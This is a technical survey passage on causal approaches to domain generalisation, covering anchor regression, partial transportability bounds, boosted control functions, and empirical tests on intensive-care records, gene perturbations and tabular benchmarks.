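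Let $R_0(b)$ be the risk in the reference environment. Let $M$ describe the seen shifts and $\gamma$ their strength, and let $\gamma'$ be the largest mean square of a shift in an unseen direction. The largest risk over all compatible models and permitted shifts is

$$R_0(b)+\gamma(\beta_S-b)^\top M(\beta_S-b)+\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|b_U\|\big)^2,$$

where $b_U$ is the part of the predictor's coefficients that lies in the unseen directions. Every compatible model has the same first two terms. The last term comes from the gap between the true coefficients and the predictor's. The gap is widest when the undetermined part of the truth has its full length and points the opposite way from $b_U$.

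For example, suppose the training hospitals differed in delay but never in dosing. In the reference hospital, the two covariates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the least-squares slope on dose is 1, and $C_{\ker}=1$. The table shows how much the dose adds to the worst-case risk, compared with least squares in a hospital where dosing doesn't shift.

| Mean-square shift in dose | Best slope on dose | Added risk, best slope | Added risk, slope 1 | Added risk, slope 0 |
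|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 16.00 | 5.00 |

Least squares and anchor regression both use a slope of 1 on dose here, whatever the value of $\gamma$. As the shift grows, their added risk rises four times as fast as the best predictor's. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that anchor regression is optimal in the limit as the unseen shifts shrink to zero. When unseen shifts are large, the optimal predictor does not use the directions of those shifts, and anchor regression falls short of the best guarantee unless its coefficients in those directions already happen to be zero. Their simulations agreed with the theory. When test shifts stayed in seen directions, anchor regression's error levelled off while that of least squares kept rising. With unseen shifts, both errors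 rose steeply, while the new estimator's error stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

Even the best predictor's guarantee gets worse without limit as the unseen shift grows, because the term $C_{\ker}^2\gamma'$ remains whatever slope is chosen. The advice to ignore the dose follows from an assumption that allows the dose's true effect to be positive or negative. In the delay example, both candidates, 0.5 and 1, were positive, and the best slope was well above zero. A pharmacologist who knows the sign of a drug's effect cannot express it through a bound on length.

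Kostin and colleagues suggest also using the calculation to choose which intervention to try next. The compatible model on which a given predictor performs worst indicates which intervention would be most informative.

### Bounds from a graph and several populations

A bound on coefficients suits linear models. For categorical variables, the designer can instead combine a selection diagram with data from several places. Suppose half the patients in one hospital take a drug, and 10% of those who take it have an adverse outcome. The doctors there chose whom to treat partly by frailty, which nobody recorded. A new hospital has equally frail patients but gives everyone the drug.

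Patients like the present takers make up half of the new population and contribute 5 percentage points to its adverse rate. The records don't show how the others would react to the drug, so they may contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. The rate is therefore between 5% and 55%. In a second hospital with equally frail patients, 80% take the drug and 15% of the takers have an adverse outcome. By the same argument, the rate in the new population is between 12% and 32%. If the outcome's mechanism is the same in all three hospitals, both ranges are valid, and a predictor that never forecasts an adverse outcome is wrong for at most 32% of the new patients. More records from the same two hospitals would not narrow the range much.

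Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They seek the largest risk in the target population among all causal models that reproduce the data from the source populations and respect the selection diagram. To do this, they replace the hidden variables with response types. For a yes-or-no drug and outcome, there are four types of patient: those who have the adverse outcome with or without the drug, those who never have it, those who have it only with the drug and those who have it only without. A model is then a set of probabilities, one for each combination of type and treatment. If two populations share a mechanism, the corresponding types must have the same probabilities in both. In the drug example, the worst case can be found by solving a linear programme. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove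 that the bound is tight in general, meaning that some compatible model attains it.

The number of response types grows very fast with the number of causes. An outcome with five yes-or-no causes has $2^{32}$ of them, over four billion. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent each mechanism by a neural network and use the same network wherever the diagram shows a shared mechanism. Their algorithm, Neural-TR, first estimates the parts of the target distribution that the data determine. It then adjusts the remaining networks to make the predictor's risk as large as possible while still fitting the source data well.

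The Causal Robust Optimization algorithm uses this search to train a classifier:

1. Start with an arbitrary classifier and find the compatible target population in which it does worst.
2. Generate data from that population and add them to a collection.
3. Train a new classifier to minimise its largest error over the datasets in the collection.
4. Find the worst population for the new classifier, and repeat until its error there is hardly larger than its largest error on the collection.

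If each search finds the true worst case and the samples are large, the final classifier has the smallest possible worst-case risk given the data and the diagram.

Jalaldoust and colleagues tested the new algorithm on images of handwritten digits. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one source population and 80% in the other, and the causal diagram allowed the colour mechanism to change. The worst-case error, calculated with Neural-TR, was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for invariant risk minimisation, all worse than guessing. The new algorithm's second classifier relied on colour. The next adversarial population reversed the colours, and the third classifier used the digit's shape instead. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the same as for a classifier trained on grey images. The other methods did not have the diagram, so the comparison mostly shows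 how much knowing it helps.

The search for the worst model can stop too early and make a predictor look safer than it is, as happened in one simulation. The outcome $Y$ depends on whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no causes are present, but a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. A covariate $W$ indicates this factor, and another covariate $Z$ copies the outcome 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. The mechanisms of $W$ and the causes may change. Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 5% for predicting from $Z$ alone. But their assumptions also permit a population in which nearly every case has exactly one cause present and $W$ records the hidden factor correctly. There, $W$ almost always disagrees with the outcome, so $Z$ is wrong in nearly 10% of cases. Predicting from $Z$ is still better than using the causes, which gives an error of 20%.

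A graph may also leave a range too wide to be useful. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) narrows it with a number $\Gamma$ that limits how strongly treatment can depend on the outcome beyond what the recorded covariates explain. If hidden traits in the first hospital above at most double or halve a patient's odds of getting the drug, each taker stands for 1.5 to 3 patients of the new hospital, and the adverse rate is between 7.5% and 15% instead of between 5% and 55%. Nobody can confirm from the records that 2 is the right limit.

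### Curves beyond the data

When relations are nonlinear, a designer needs to know when the causal function is the right target, whether the data determine it, and how it extends beyond the range of the training data. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* addresses all three questions for outcomes of the form $Y:=g(X)+\xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and includes the effects of hidden confounders.

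An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes the covariates independent of the hidden confounders, as a fixed-dose protocol does for dose and frailty. Under such an intervention, the squared error of any predictor $f$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+\mathbb{E}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big],$$

which is at least $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$, the causal function's error under every intervention on the covariates. The uncertainty set therefore needs only one confounding-removing intervention for the causal function to have the smallest worst-case risk. Without one, another function may do better, but any function that does at least as well in the worst case differs from $g$ by a mean square of at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$.

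This result does not identify the causal function. In the delay example, if some hospital admits patients on a schedule that ignores frailty, the best slope is the causal one, but the designer can't tell from the records whether that slope is 1 or 0.5. To find out, the designer needs a further assumption or more data, such as a valid instrumental variable.

For some interventions, even knowing the causal function doesn't guarantee a near-optimal predictor. Suppose a new policy sets the dose to $i$ times the patient's frailty. Nobody has recorded frailty, so the data don't determine its scale. Models that agree on every recorded quantity, including the causal effect of the dose, can then imply different relations between dose and severity under the policy. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* shows that no predictor comes close to the optimum in all of these models, and that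 every linear predictor except the causal one can do arbitrarily badly. Shift interventions avoid this problem because they don't change how frailty influences the dose.

The remaining difficulty is extrapolation, as for a patient of 90 when the oldest on record was 85. If the designer assumes only that the causal function is continuous, then for any predictor some model fits the data perfectly and makes the predictor's worst-case risk as far above the optimum as one likes. Stronger assumptions lead to stronger guarantees:

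| Assumption about the causal function | Guarantee outside the training range |
|---|---|
| Continuous | None |
| Slope never steeper than $K$ | Excess risk of at most $4\delta^2K^2+4\delta K\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$ |
| Continues as a straight line | Same as inside the range |

Here $\delta$ is the largest distance from a test case to the training range. The last two guarantees assume that the data determine the causal function inside that range. The formula applies when the set contains at least one intervention that removes confounding. If all the interventions remove confounding, the second term disappears.

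For instance, if severity changes by at most 0.1 per year of age, two permitted curves that agree at 85 can differ by at most 1 at 90. With $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)=1$, the bound on the excess risk is then 3, or 1 if every intervention removes confounding. For a patient of 95, these bounds rise to 8 and 4. We cannot confirm from younger patients' records that severity still changes by at most 0.1 per year at 90.

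Even when the outcome mechanism is linear, the problem remains if the shift comes through an anchor. If distance from the hospital may affect delay in any continuous way, the records don't show how late patients will arrive from twice as far away as any patient in the records. With hidden confounding, every linear predictor except the causal one can then have an arbitrarily large excess risk. Anchor regression avoids this by assuming that the anchor's effect is also linear.

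*A causal framework for distribution generalization* also presents NILE, a method that relies on the straight-line assumption. NILE uses an anchor as an instrument to fit a smooth curve within the range of the data, then extends the curve as a straight line at each end. In simulations with 200 records and hidden confounding, it had a lower worst-case error under strong interventions than ordinary regression or a standard nonlinear instrumental-variable method. The true curves in those simulations were straight outside the central range, so they satisfied NILE's main assumption by design.

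### Boosted control functions

Sometimes a designer can predict well under shifts without knowing the causal function. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, consider the model

$$X=MZ+V,\qquad Y=g(X)+U,$$

where $Z$ is a vector of anchors that the records contain only for training. The hidden terms $U$ and $V$ may depend on each other but not on $Z$. The function $g$ may be nonlinear. Future distributions of $Z$ may differ, but $M$, $g$ and the distribution of the hidden terms stay the same.

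Econometricians handle such confounding with a control function. They estimate $V$ as the part of $X$ that $Z$ does not explain, then regress the outcome on $X$ and $V$ in the form $g(X)+h(V)$. The control function $h(V)$ is the average of $U$ given $V$. When $Z$ moves the covariates in too few directions, several pairs $(g, h)$ fit equally well.

Gnecco and colleagues give an example with two covariates, $X_1=Z+V_1$ and $X_2=Z+V_2$. Think of $Z$ as distance from the hospital, which delays both the patient's arrival and the first blood test by the same amount. The causal function is $X_1$, and the average of $U$ given $V_1$ and $V_2$ is $V_1$. But since $V_1=X_1-X_2+V_2$,

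$$X_1+V_1=(2X_1-X_2)+V_2.$$

The data therefore can't show whether the causal function is $X_1$ or $2X_1-X_2$. The difference $X_1-X_2$ equals $V_1-V_2$, so changes in distance have no effect on it. It also carries information about the hidden term. The boosted control function adds this information to the causal function:

$$f_\star(x)=g(x)+\mathbb{E}\big[h(V)\mid R^\top X=R^\top x\big],$$

where $R^\top X$ contains the combinations of covariates that $Z$ does not move. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent and normal with variance 1, the average of $V_1$ given the difference is half the difference. Starting from $X_1$, the formula gives $1.5X_1-0.5X_2$. Starting from $2X_1-X_2$ gives the same predictor. The data determine the boosted control function even though they don't determine the causal function.

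With $Z$ of variance 1 in training and further outcome noise of variance 0.5, the expected squared errors are:

| Predictor | Training | $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ rises to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, $(5X_1-X_2)/3$ | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| $X_1$ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| $2X_1-X_2$ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Boosted control function | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this linear example, anchor regression approaches the same predictor as $\gamma$ grows. Gnecco and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear functions. Many methods require only that the average residual be zero at each training value of $Z$, which can be too weak for nonlinear functions. In another of their examples, $X=Z+V$ and $X has no effect on the outcome, so the true function is zero everywhere. A jagged function meets that requirement and has a training error of 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the true function. If $Z$ moves from its training values of $-1$, 0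 and 1 to 3, the jagged function's error rises to 1.67 while the true function's stays at 0.67. Gnecco and colleagues instead require the whole distribution of residuals to stay the same under every permitted distribution of $Z$.

The boosted control function provably has the smallest worst-case risk under shifts in $Z$. The data identify it if any two ways of splitting the regression into a function of $X$ and a function of $V$ differ only by a function of the combinations of $X$ that $Z$ does not move. As with other nonlinear methods, either the training data must cover the test range or the family of functions must determine how the curve continues beyond the training range.

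This guarantee does not cover shifts in directions absent from the training data. If the arrival delay $X_1$ rises by 5 and $X_2$ does not, the boosted control function's error rises from 1.00 to 7.25, whether the causal function is $X_1$ or $2X_1-X_2$. Predicting from $X_1$ alone has an error of 1.50 in the first case and 26.50 in the second.

### Guarantees without a full causal model

Two methods from 2026 give guarantees under fewer causal assumptions, but these guarantees still don't cover directions of change that the training data never show. The bound of Berarducci and colleagues holds even with hidden confounding, but it allows extra variation only where the two training environments differed. If dosing varied in the same way in both environments, a hospital where doses vary much more is outside the set, whatever strength is chosen.

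The synthetic environments of Yang and colleagues protect against a different mix of predicted severities just as well when frailty is unrecorded. The weights depend only on the prediction, so reweighting leaves the distribution of the outcome given the covariates unchanged. Unrecorded frailty is a problem only when the designer wants the causal function, because it can violate the orthogonality condition. If the additive-noise model is also wrong, the method still selects a predictor with the lowest training risk among those whose errors are equally large at every level of prediction. Several predictors may tie, and they can behave differently when a mechanism changes.

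## Do these predictors hold up on real data?

The guarantees hold only when the shift matches the designer's assumptions. Researchers know which mechanisms changed when they make the interventions themselves in a laboratory, but nobody knows this for hospital or survey records. A poor result with such records may mean either that the method failed or that the shift lay outside its uncertainty set.

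### A light tunnel with known interventions

Kühne and colleagues used a light tunnel, a computer-controlled laboratory device. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines along the tunnel, and sensors measure infrared and visible light at three positions. The researchers computed a yes-or-no outcome from the infrared reading at the first position. The task was to predict this outcome from the lamp settings and readings from other sensors.

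An opponent with access to the finished predictor could then interfere with both sensors at the third position. The opponent tried up to 49 prepared environments on batches of 500 observations and picked the one that gave the lowest average prediction. The researchers varied how many environments were available, starting with those closest to a reference condition.

The tunnel's builders had published partial information about its causal graph. If every missing arrow means no effect, only the lamp links the sensors to one another, and the stable blanket contains only the lamp settings. The training data contradicted this graph, because in most training environments sensors of the same type at different positions remained associated after the tests accounted for the lamp. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden confounder such as background light. A reading at the second position would then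 help to predict the outcome, because it indicates how much background light there is. With this confounder in the graph, the stable blanket consists of the lamp settings and both readings at the second position.

Stabilised classification, the version of stabilised regression for yes-or-no outcomes, found the same set without a graph, using data from three training environments. No other subset passed both filters. The predictor based on this set had the lowest squared error once the opponent could choose from about five or more of the 49 environments. The predictor based on the lamp alone had a higher error in the reference condition. The predictor based on all variables did worst when many environments were available, and it was the only one whose average prediction the opponent could change substantially.

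Here the shift did match the assumed interventions, because the experimenters restricted the opponent to two known targets. The result supports choosing covariates by a test for invariance when the graph is uncertain. However, Kühne and colleagues measured each predictor's error in the environment that suited the opponent, which may not have the largest error, so the experiment doesn't give the worst-case risk over all 49 environments. The selection presumably also relied on the third pair of sensors having already behaved differently across the training environments, whereas the marker machine was the same in every training hospital.

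### Gene perturbations in single cells

Biologists can suppress one chosen gene in each cell and then measure the activity of many genes in that cell. Cells with the same suppressed gene form one environment, and cells without a suppressed gene can serve as a reference. Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on this kind of data.

The results described earlier come from the 50 test environments where least squares did worst, which puts least squares at a disadvantage. If two predictors are equally good and their errors vary independently by chance across environments, keeping only the environments where one did badly will make the other look better. A comparison over all the test environments, or over environments chosen before fitting any model, would not have this bias.

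Yang and colleagues used the same experimental set-up on data from RPE1, a line of human retinal cells. They combined DRIG with their reweighting penalty, which they computed within each environment, and report that the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. Adding DRIG to the penalty had brought no improvement in their simulation with a weak anchor, so the cell data are the better evidence for using both.

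The experimenters know which gene they suppressed, but the resulting change may not have the form that DRIG assumes. Suppressing a gene weakens or removes the influence of the genes that normally regulate it. DRIG's model can treat this as a change in the noise, but its guarantee also requires the untreated reference cells to have the smallest mean squares in every direction. A suppressed gene may vary less than it does in those cells, which can violate the condition.

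### Natural shifts and small gains

Natural shifts are harder to interpret. Rothenhäusler and colleagues reported that anchor regression protected against distribution shifts and made variable selection more replicable across datasets. In the air-pollution data of Oberst and colleagues, the gain was only about 1%, even when validation chose extra protection. Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on intensive-care records as well as on cells. Across all their experiments, they report, the adaptive versions, which use data from the new site, often predicted substantially better than other methods.

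The largest test so far is *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, in which Londschien, Burger and colleagues combined nine databases covering 400,000 patients on three continents. They predicted blood levels of creatinine (a measure of kidney function) 24 hours ahead and lactate (which rises when circulation fails) 4 hours ahead. They also predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours or circulatory failure within 8 hours. Each task had between 100 and 200 covariates, and the anchor was the database each record came from.

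Before looking at the results, the researchers set aside three databases as especially unlike the others. One covers 12 hospitals around Chicago and has sparser records, one comes from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, and one contains only patients with suspected infections in Zigong. They trained on the other six, or on five when testing on the sixth. The baselines were the same models at $\gamma=1$, which are ordinary linear regression and boosted trees. The table shows the approximate gains from a larger $\gamma$.

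| Outcome and model | Where the predictor was tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, boosted trees | 207 US hospitals, a European hospital, older records from a Boston hospital, Chicago area | 1% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, boosted trees | Children's hospital in Zhejiang | 3% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, linear model | Salzburg, Zigong, children's hospital in Zhejiang | 1–3% lower squared error |
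| Kidney injury, boosted trees | Some of the databases | 1% higher precision–recall score |
| Kidney injury, boosted trees | Children's hospital in Zhejiang | 4% higher precision–recall score |

The precision–recall score summarises how well a model finds rare events without raising too many false alarms. For lactate and circulatory failure, a larger $\gamma$ helped in some databases, and these were often among the three set aside.

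To interpret such percentages, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the new hospital a model trained only on those patients would need to match the external model. For several targets, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary one. This held for boosted trees on the older Boston records, and for the linear model on the 207 US hospitals, Salzburg and Zigong. For the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the external models. The 3% gain there was worth few patients because the external data were of little use to begin with.

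Nobody knows whether these shifts match anchor regression's assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt it. The hospitals differ in equipment, software, treatment policy and admission rules, and some rarely recorded blood pressure. Few of these differences are shift interventions. Boosted trees also have no proven worst-case guarantee at finite $\gamma$. The gains are evidence that making average errors more similar across hospitals can help in practice, but they don't confirm that the new hospitals belonged to the uncertainty set.

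The method is easier to use than the theory suggests because it can help even when other variables in the model cause the anchor, which the theory rules out. Staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so other variables can influence them, but using the codes as the anchor still improved lactate predictions for some of the new hospitals.

### Why the hospitals could not settle gamma

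The gains in the table require a good choice of $\gamma$. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and picked the $\gamma$ with the lowest average error on the omitted databases. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for hospitals like those in the training data but too small for the three unusual ones. A designer who followed this rule would have missed part of the gain where the shift was largest.

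Choosing $\gamma$ by the largest error instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, because some hospitals' patients are harder to predict. The differences in error between databases were far larger than any change in error from adjusting $\gamma$. In anchor regression's model, by contrast, the noise is the same everywhere, so the hospital with the largest error is the one with the most damaging shift.

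The delay example shows what can go wrong. Suppose one hospital has no shift but an outcome noise variance of 10, and another has the usual noise variance of 1 but patients who arrive 3 units late.

| Predictor | No shift, noisy outcome | Delay of 3, usual noise |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 12.22 | 7.22 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 13.02 | 4.76 |

Both predictors have their largest error at the noisy hospital, and least squares does better there, so it has the smaller maximum error. But compared with least squares, anchor regression lowers the error by 2.46 at the shifted hospital and raises it by only 0.80 at the noisy one. Comparing each error with the best achievable error at that hospital would remove the distortion caused by noise, but estimating the best error requires enough outcomes from that hospital.

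Setting $\gamma$ from an expected size of shift was also difficult, because the best $\gamma$ depended on the linear models' ordinary penalty on large coefficients. When the researchers made that penalty ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ became roughly ten times smaller. They know of no theory that explains this. So a manager can't directly convert an estimate of how late patients might arrive into a value of $\gamma$ when the model has other penalties.

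### Sixteen tasks in which all features did better

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It covers 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a collection of datasets with natural shifts between groups, places or periods. In the diabetes task, for example, the groups differ in race.

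For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and sorted the features by their relation to the outcome. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added those that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome, or that might both affect it and be affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. They classified high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes.

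| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for robustness on each set of features, trying 50 settings per method. They chose the settings by accuracy on validation data from the training domains, without looking at the new domain. They trained about half a million models for the main results and their robustness tests.

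In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new one, allowing for statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal set came next, and those that used the causal set came last. In seven tasks, the models based on the causal set did little more than predict the more common outcome for everybody. Accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with the causal set in seven tasks. It fell clearly less with the causal set only for hospital mortality, where the causal model again predicted the more common outcome.

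Eight tasks had enough training domains to run five methods that look for invariance in the data, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation. None improved on an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned direct causes in only one of six tasks. A search for invariant subsets did work in the light tunnel, but the tunnel had few variables and the experimenters had produced clean interventions.

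These experiments did not include anchor regression or DRIG. They are evidence against discarding every feature that isn't a cause and against the invariance methods tested. They have less bearing on predictors that keep those features but limit their influence in proportion to the expected shift.

### Were the causal features the wrong ones?

Since Nastl and Hardt chose the features by judgement, some of their choices may be wrong. They tested this by removing one causal feature at a time and by adding one feature at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these subsets beat the full set in the new domain, and those that did were all in one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. In that task, accuracy rose when the model's inputs left out which skill the question tested, although that skill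 clearly affects the answer.

These checks make it unlikely that a single misplaced feature explains the result. They are weaker evidence against several mistakes at once, because even the task with 19 features has over 524,000 subsets, and 500 random ones cover about 0.1% of them. The checks also can't account for a cause that nobody recorded, since they only rearrange the recorded features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked for such problems in Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift, a change in the relation between a feature and the outcome. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many features labelled causal had the largest concept shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task and age in a task about public health insurance. Many of the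 other features hardly shifted. They conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders.

There is a third possibility if concept shift is measured one feature at a time. In theory, the relation between the outcome and all of its direct causes together is stable, but the relation with a single cause can change whenever the other causes do. In the three-variable clinic example, the adverse rate among patients who take the drug is 0.163. If half the patients are old instead of 30%, it rises to 0.18, even though the drug is a direct cause and the outcome's mechanism is the same. A large concept shift for place of birth could arise in this way if people's education or occupation also differed between domains.

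None of these explanations helps a designer who wants to use causal features in such data. If the labels are wrong, careful reading of the research literature didn't get them right. If hidden confounders vary between domains, the recorded causes don't form an invariant set. The outcome's mechanism may also differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt give the example of small school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. They add that social scientists rarely expect a causal relation to hold everywhere.

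### Were the shifts too mild?

Another reply is that the new domains were too similar to the old ones for the causal set to show its advantage. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which

$$Y=aX+s\,b^\top R+\varepsilon.$$

Here $X$ is the feature labeled causal, $R$ contains the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. A regression on all features predicts better than a regression on $X$ alone when $s$ stays at 1, but worse when $s$ changes to $-1$.

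Suppose that $X$ and $R$ are uncorrelated with mean zero, and let $v$ be the variance of $b^\top R$. Beyond the noise, the squared error is $(1-s)^2v$ for the regression on all features and $s^2v$ for the regression on $X$. The regression on all features is therefore better whenever $s$ is above 1/2, so the relation between the other features and the outcome must lose more than half its strength before ignoring them reduces the error. Multiplying the coefficients of $R$ by 0.75 gives a smaller error than either regression for any $s$ between 0.375 and 0.875.

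In the simulation, $R$ appears in the equation that generates $Y$, and the regression on $X$ does well at $s=-1$ only because its coefficient stays fixed. This result doesn't depend on $X$ being a cause. Any other feature with an equally stable relation to $Y$ would have worked as well, which agrees with the theory of the stable blanket.

Nastl and Hardt's results fit this account. In the five tasks for which they identified effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causal features always improved accuracy in the new domain. On their own, the effects predicted barely better than a constant in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. The improvement therefore came from combining them with causes, as with temperature and the fever reducer in the infection example. But the result doesn't show whether these effects would stay stable in a third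 domain.

The other studies also suggest that the size of the shift matters. In the light tunnel, the predictor that used all the features did worst only when the opponent had many interventions to choose from. In intensive care, extra protection helped most where the new hospital was least like the training hospitals. Causal features gave the best accuracy in Nastl and Hardt's own simulations only when the shift was strong.

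Mild shifts are a good explanation of the 16 results, but they are also a reason to use all the features in data like these. Nastl and Hardt argue that if domains differ only in how often each kind of case occurs, the best prediction for each kind is the same in every domain, and a flexible model with all the features can learn it. A designer who expects a worse shift needs a specific reason, such as a new testing policy or a known change of equipment. For future tests, Nastl and Hardt suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical software.

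### Is accuracy in one new domain the wrong measure?

The minimax theorem concerns the largest error over many distributions, while each of the 16 tasks measured accuracy on one held-out set of domains. A predictor can have the smallest worst-case risk and still do worse than another predictor on a particular distribution, as the causal slope did in the delay example when the shift was small. The 16 results are therefore compatible with the theorem, as Nastl and Hardt say.

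The causal models lost more accuracy in a new domain, even though they are meant to protect against shifts. These larger losses don't prove that the outcome's mechanism changed. In classification tasks like these, a causal predictor's error can rise merely because the mix of cases changes, as in the clinic example with three variables.

This reply is a better defense of the theorem than of the method. The 16 tasks don't show that causal features help, whichever measure is used, and a worst case over natural domains is hard to measure, as the noisy hospital results showed. The light tunnel is closer to a fair test because it tests every predictor under many interventions on the same system, with the same outcome. A comparable test on people would need many sites, enough outcomes at each to estimate the best achievable error, and a list of likely changes written before anyone sees the results.

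### When the new site supplies some outcomes

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why plain training often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The training data usually don't determine which features are invariant, and even the right invariant features may predict poorly at a particular site. Both problems appeared in the 16 tasks. A designer with a few labelled cases from the new site doesn't have to choose one set of features in advance.

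They propose treating causal knowledge as a list of candidate predictors. Suppose a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms, and the designer doesn't know whether one symptom has the same relation to the disease in a new population. One candidate uses that symptom and another leaves it out. The designer trains both on the large source dataset, then uses the labelled cases from the new population to choose between them or combine them.

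For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues worked out how many labelled cases this takes, based on the difference $\Delta$ between the candidates' risks at the new site. With enough source data and a limited change in the covariates, their procedure needs a number proportional to $1/\Delta$ times the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to $1/\Delta^2$. If $\Delta$ shrinks to a tenth, their procedure needs ten times as many cases, while cross-validation may need a hundred times as many. They also prove that no procedure can reliably do better than $1/\Delta$, even with unlimited source data.

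In linear causal models, large changes in mechanisms make $\Delta$ large, so a few cases are enough to show which candidate is better. When the change is small, the candidates are hard to tell apart, and using causal knowledge may not speed up learning. Kostin and colleagues say that their tests on real-world causal benchmarks support the theory. Their predictor only has to suit one site that has already supplied outcomes, rather than protect against a whole uncertainty set.

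In the intensive-care data, the value of outside records also depended on the number of local patients. With very few, the external model worked best unchanged. With more, it worked best to keep the structure of its trees and re-estimate their predictions from local records. Once a hospital had enough patients, a model trained only on their records did best. For the children's hospital, collecting outcomes from 100 patients would have helped more than any choice of $\gamma$.

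### Larger models and more data

Some researchers hope to get robustness from scale instead of causal assumptions. According to Londschien and colleagues, Burger and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model, a large model meant for many tasks, on intensive-care data from many hospitals. Quadrupling the external data improved its predictions about as much as doubling the local data. This comparison doesn't test a causal penalty.

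The comparisons of causal and ordinary predictors described here used models much smaller than large pretrained ones. Londschien and colleagues fitted linear models and boosted trees, and most of Nastl and Hardt's neural networks were designed for tabular data. We can't tell from these experiments whether an anchor penalty or a restricted set of features would help a large pretrained model. Such a model may already have been trained on data from many environments, in which case the differences among the designer's own hospitals would describe only part of the variation behind its predictions.
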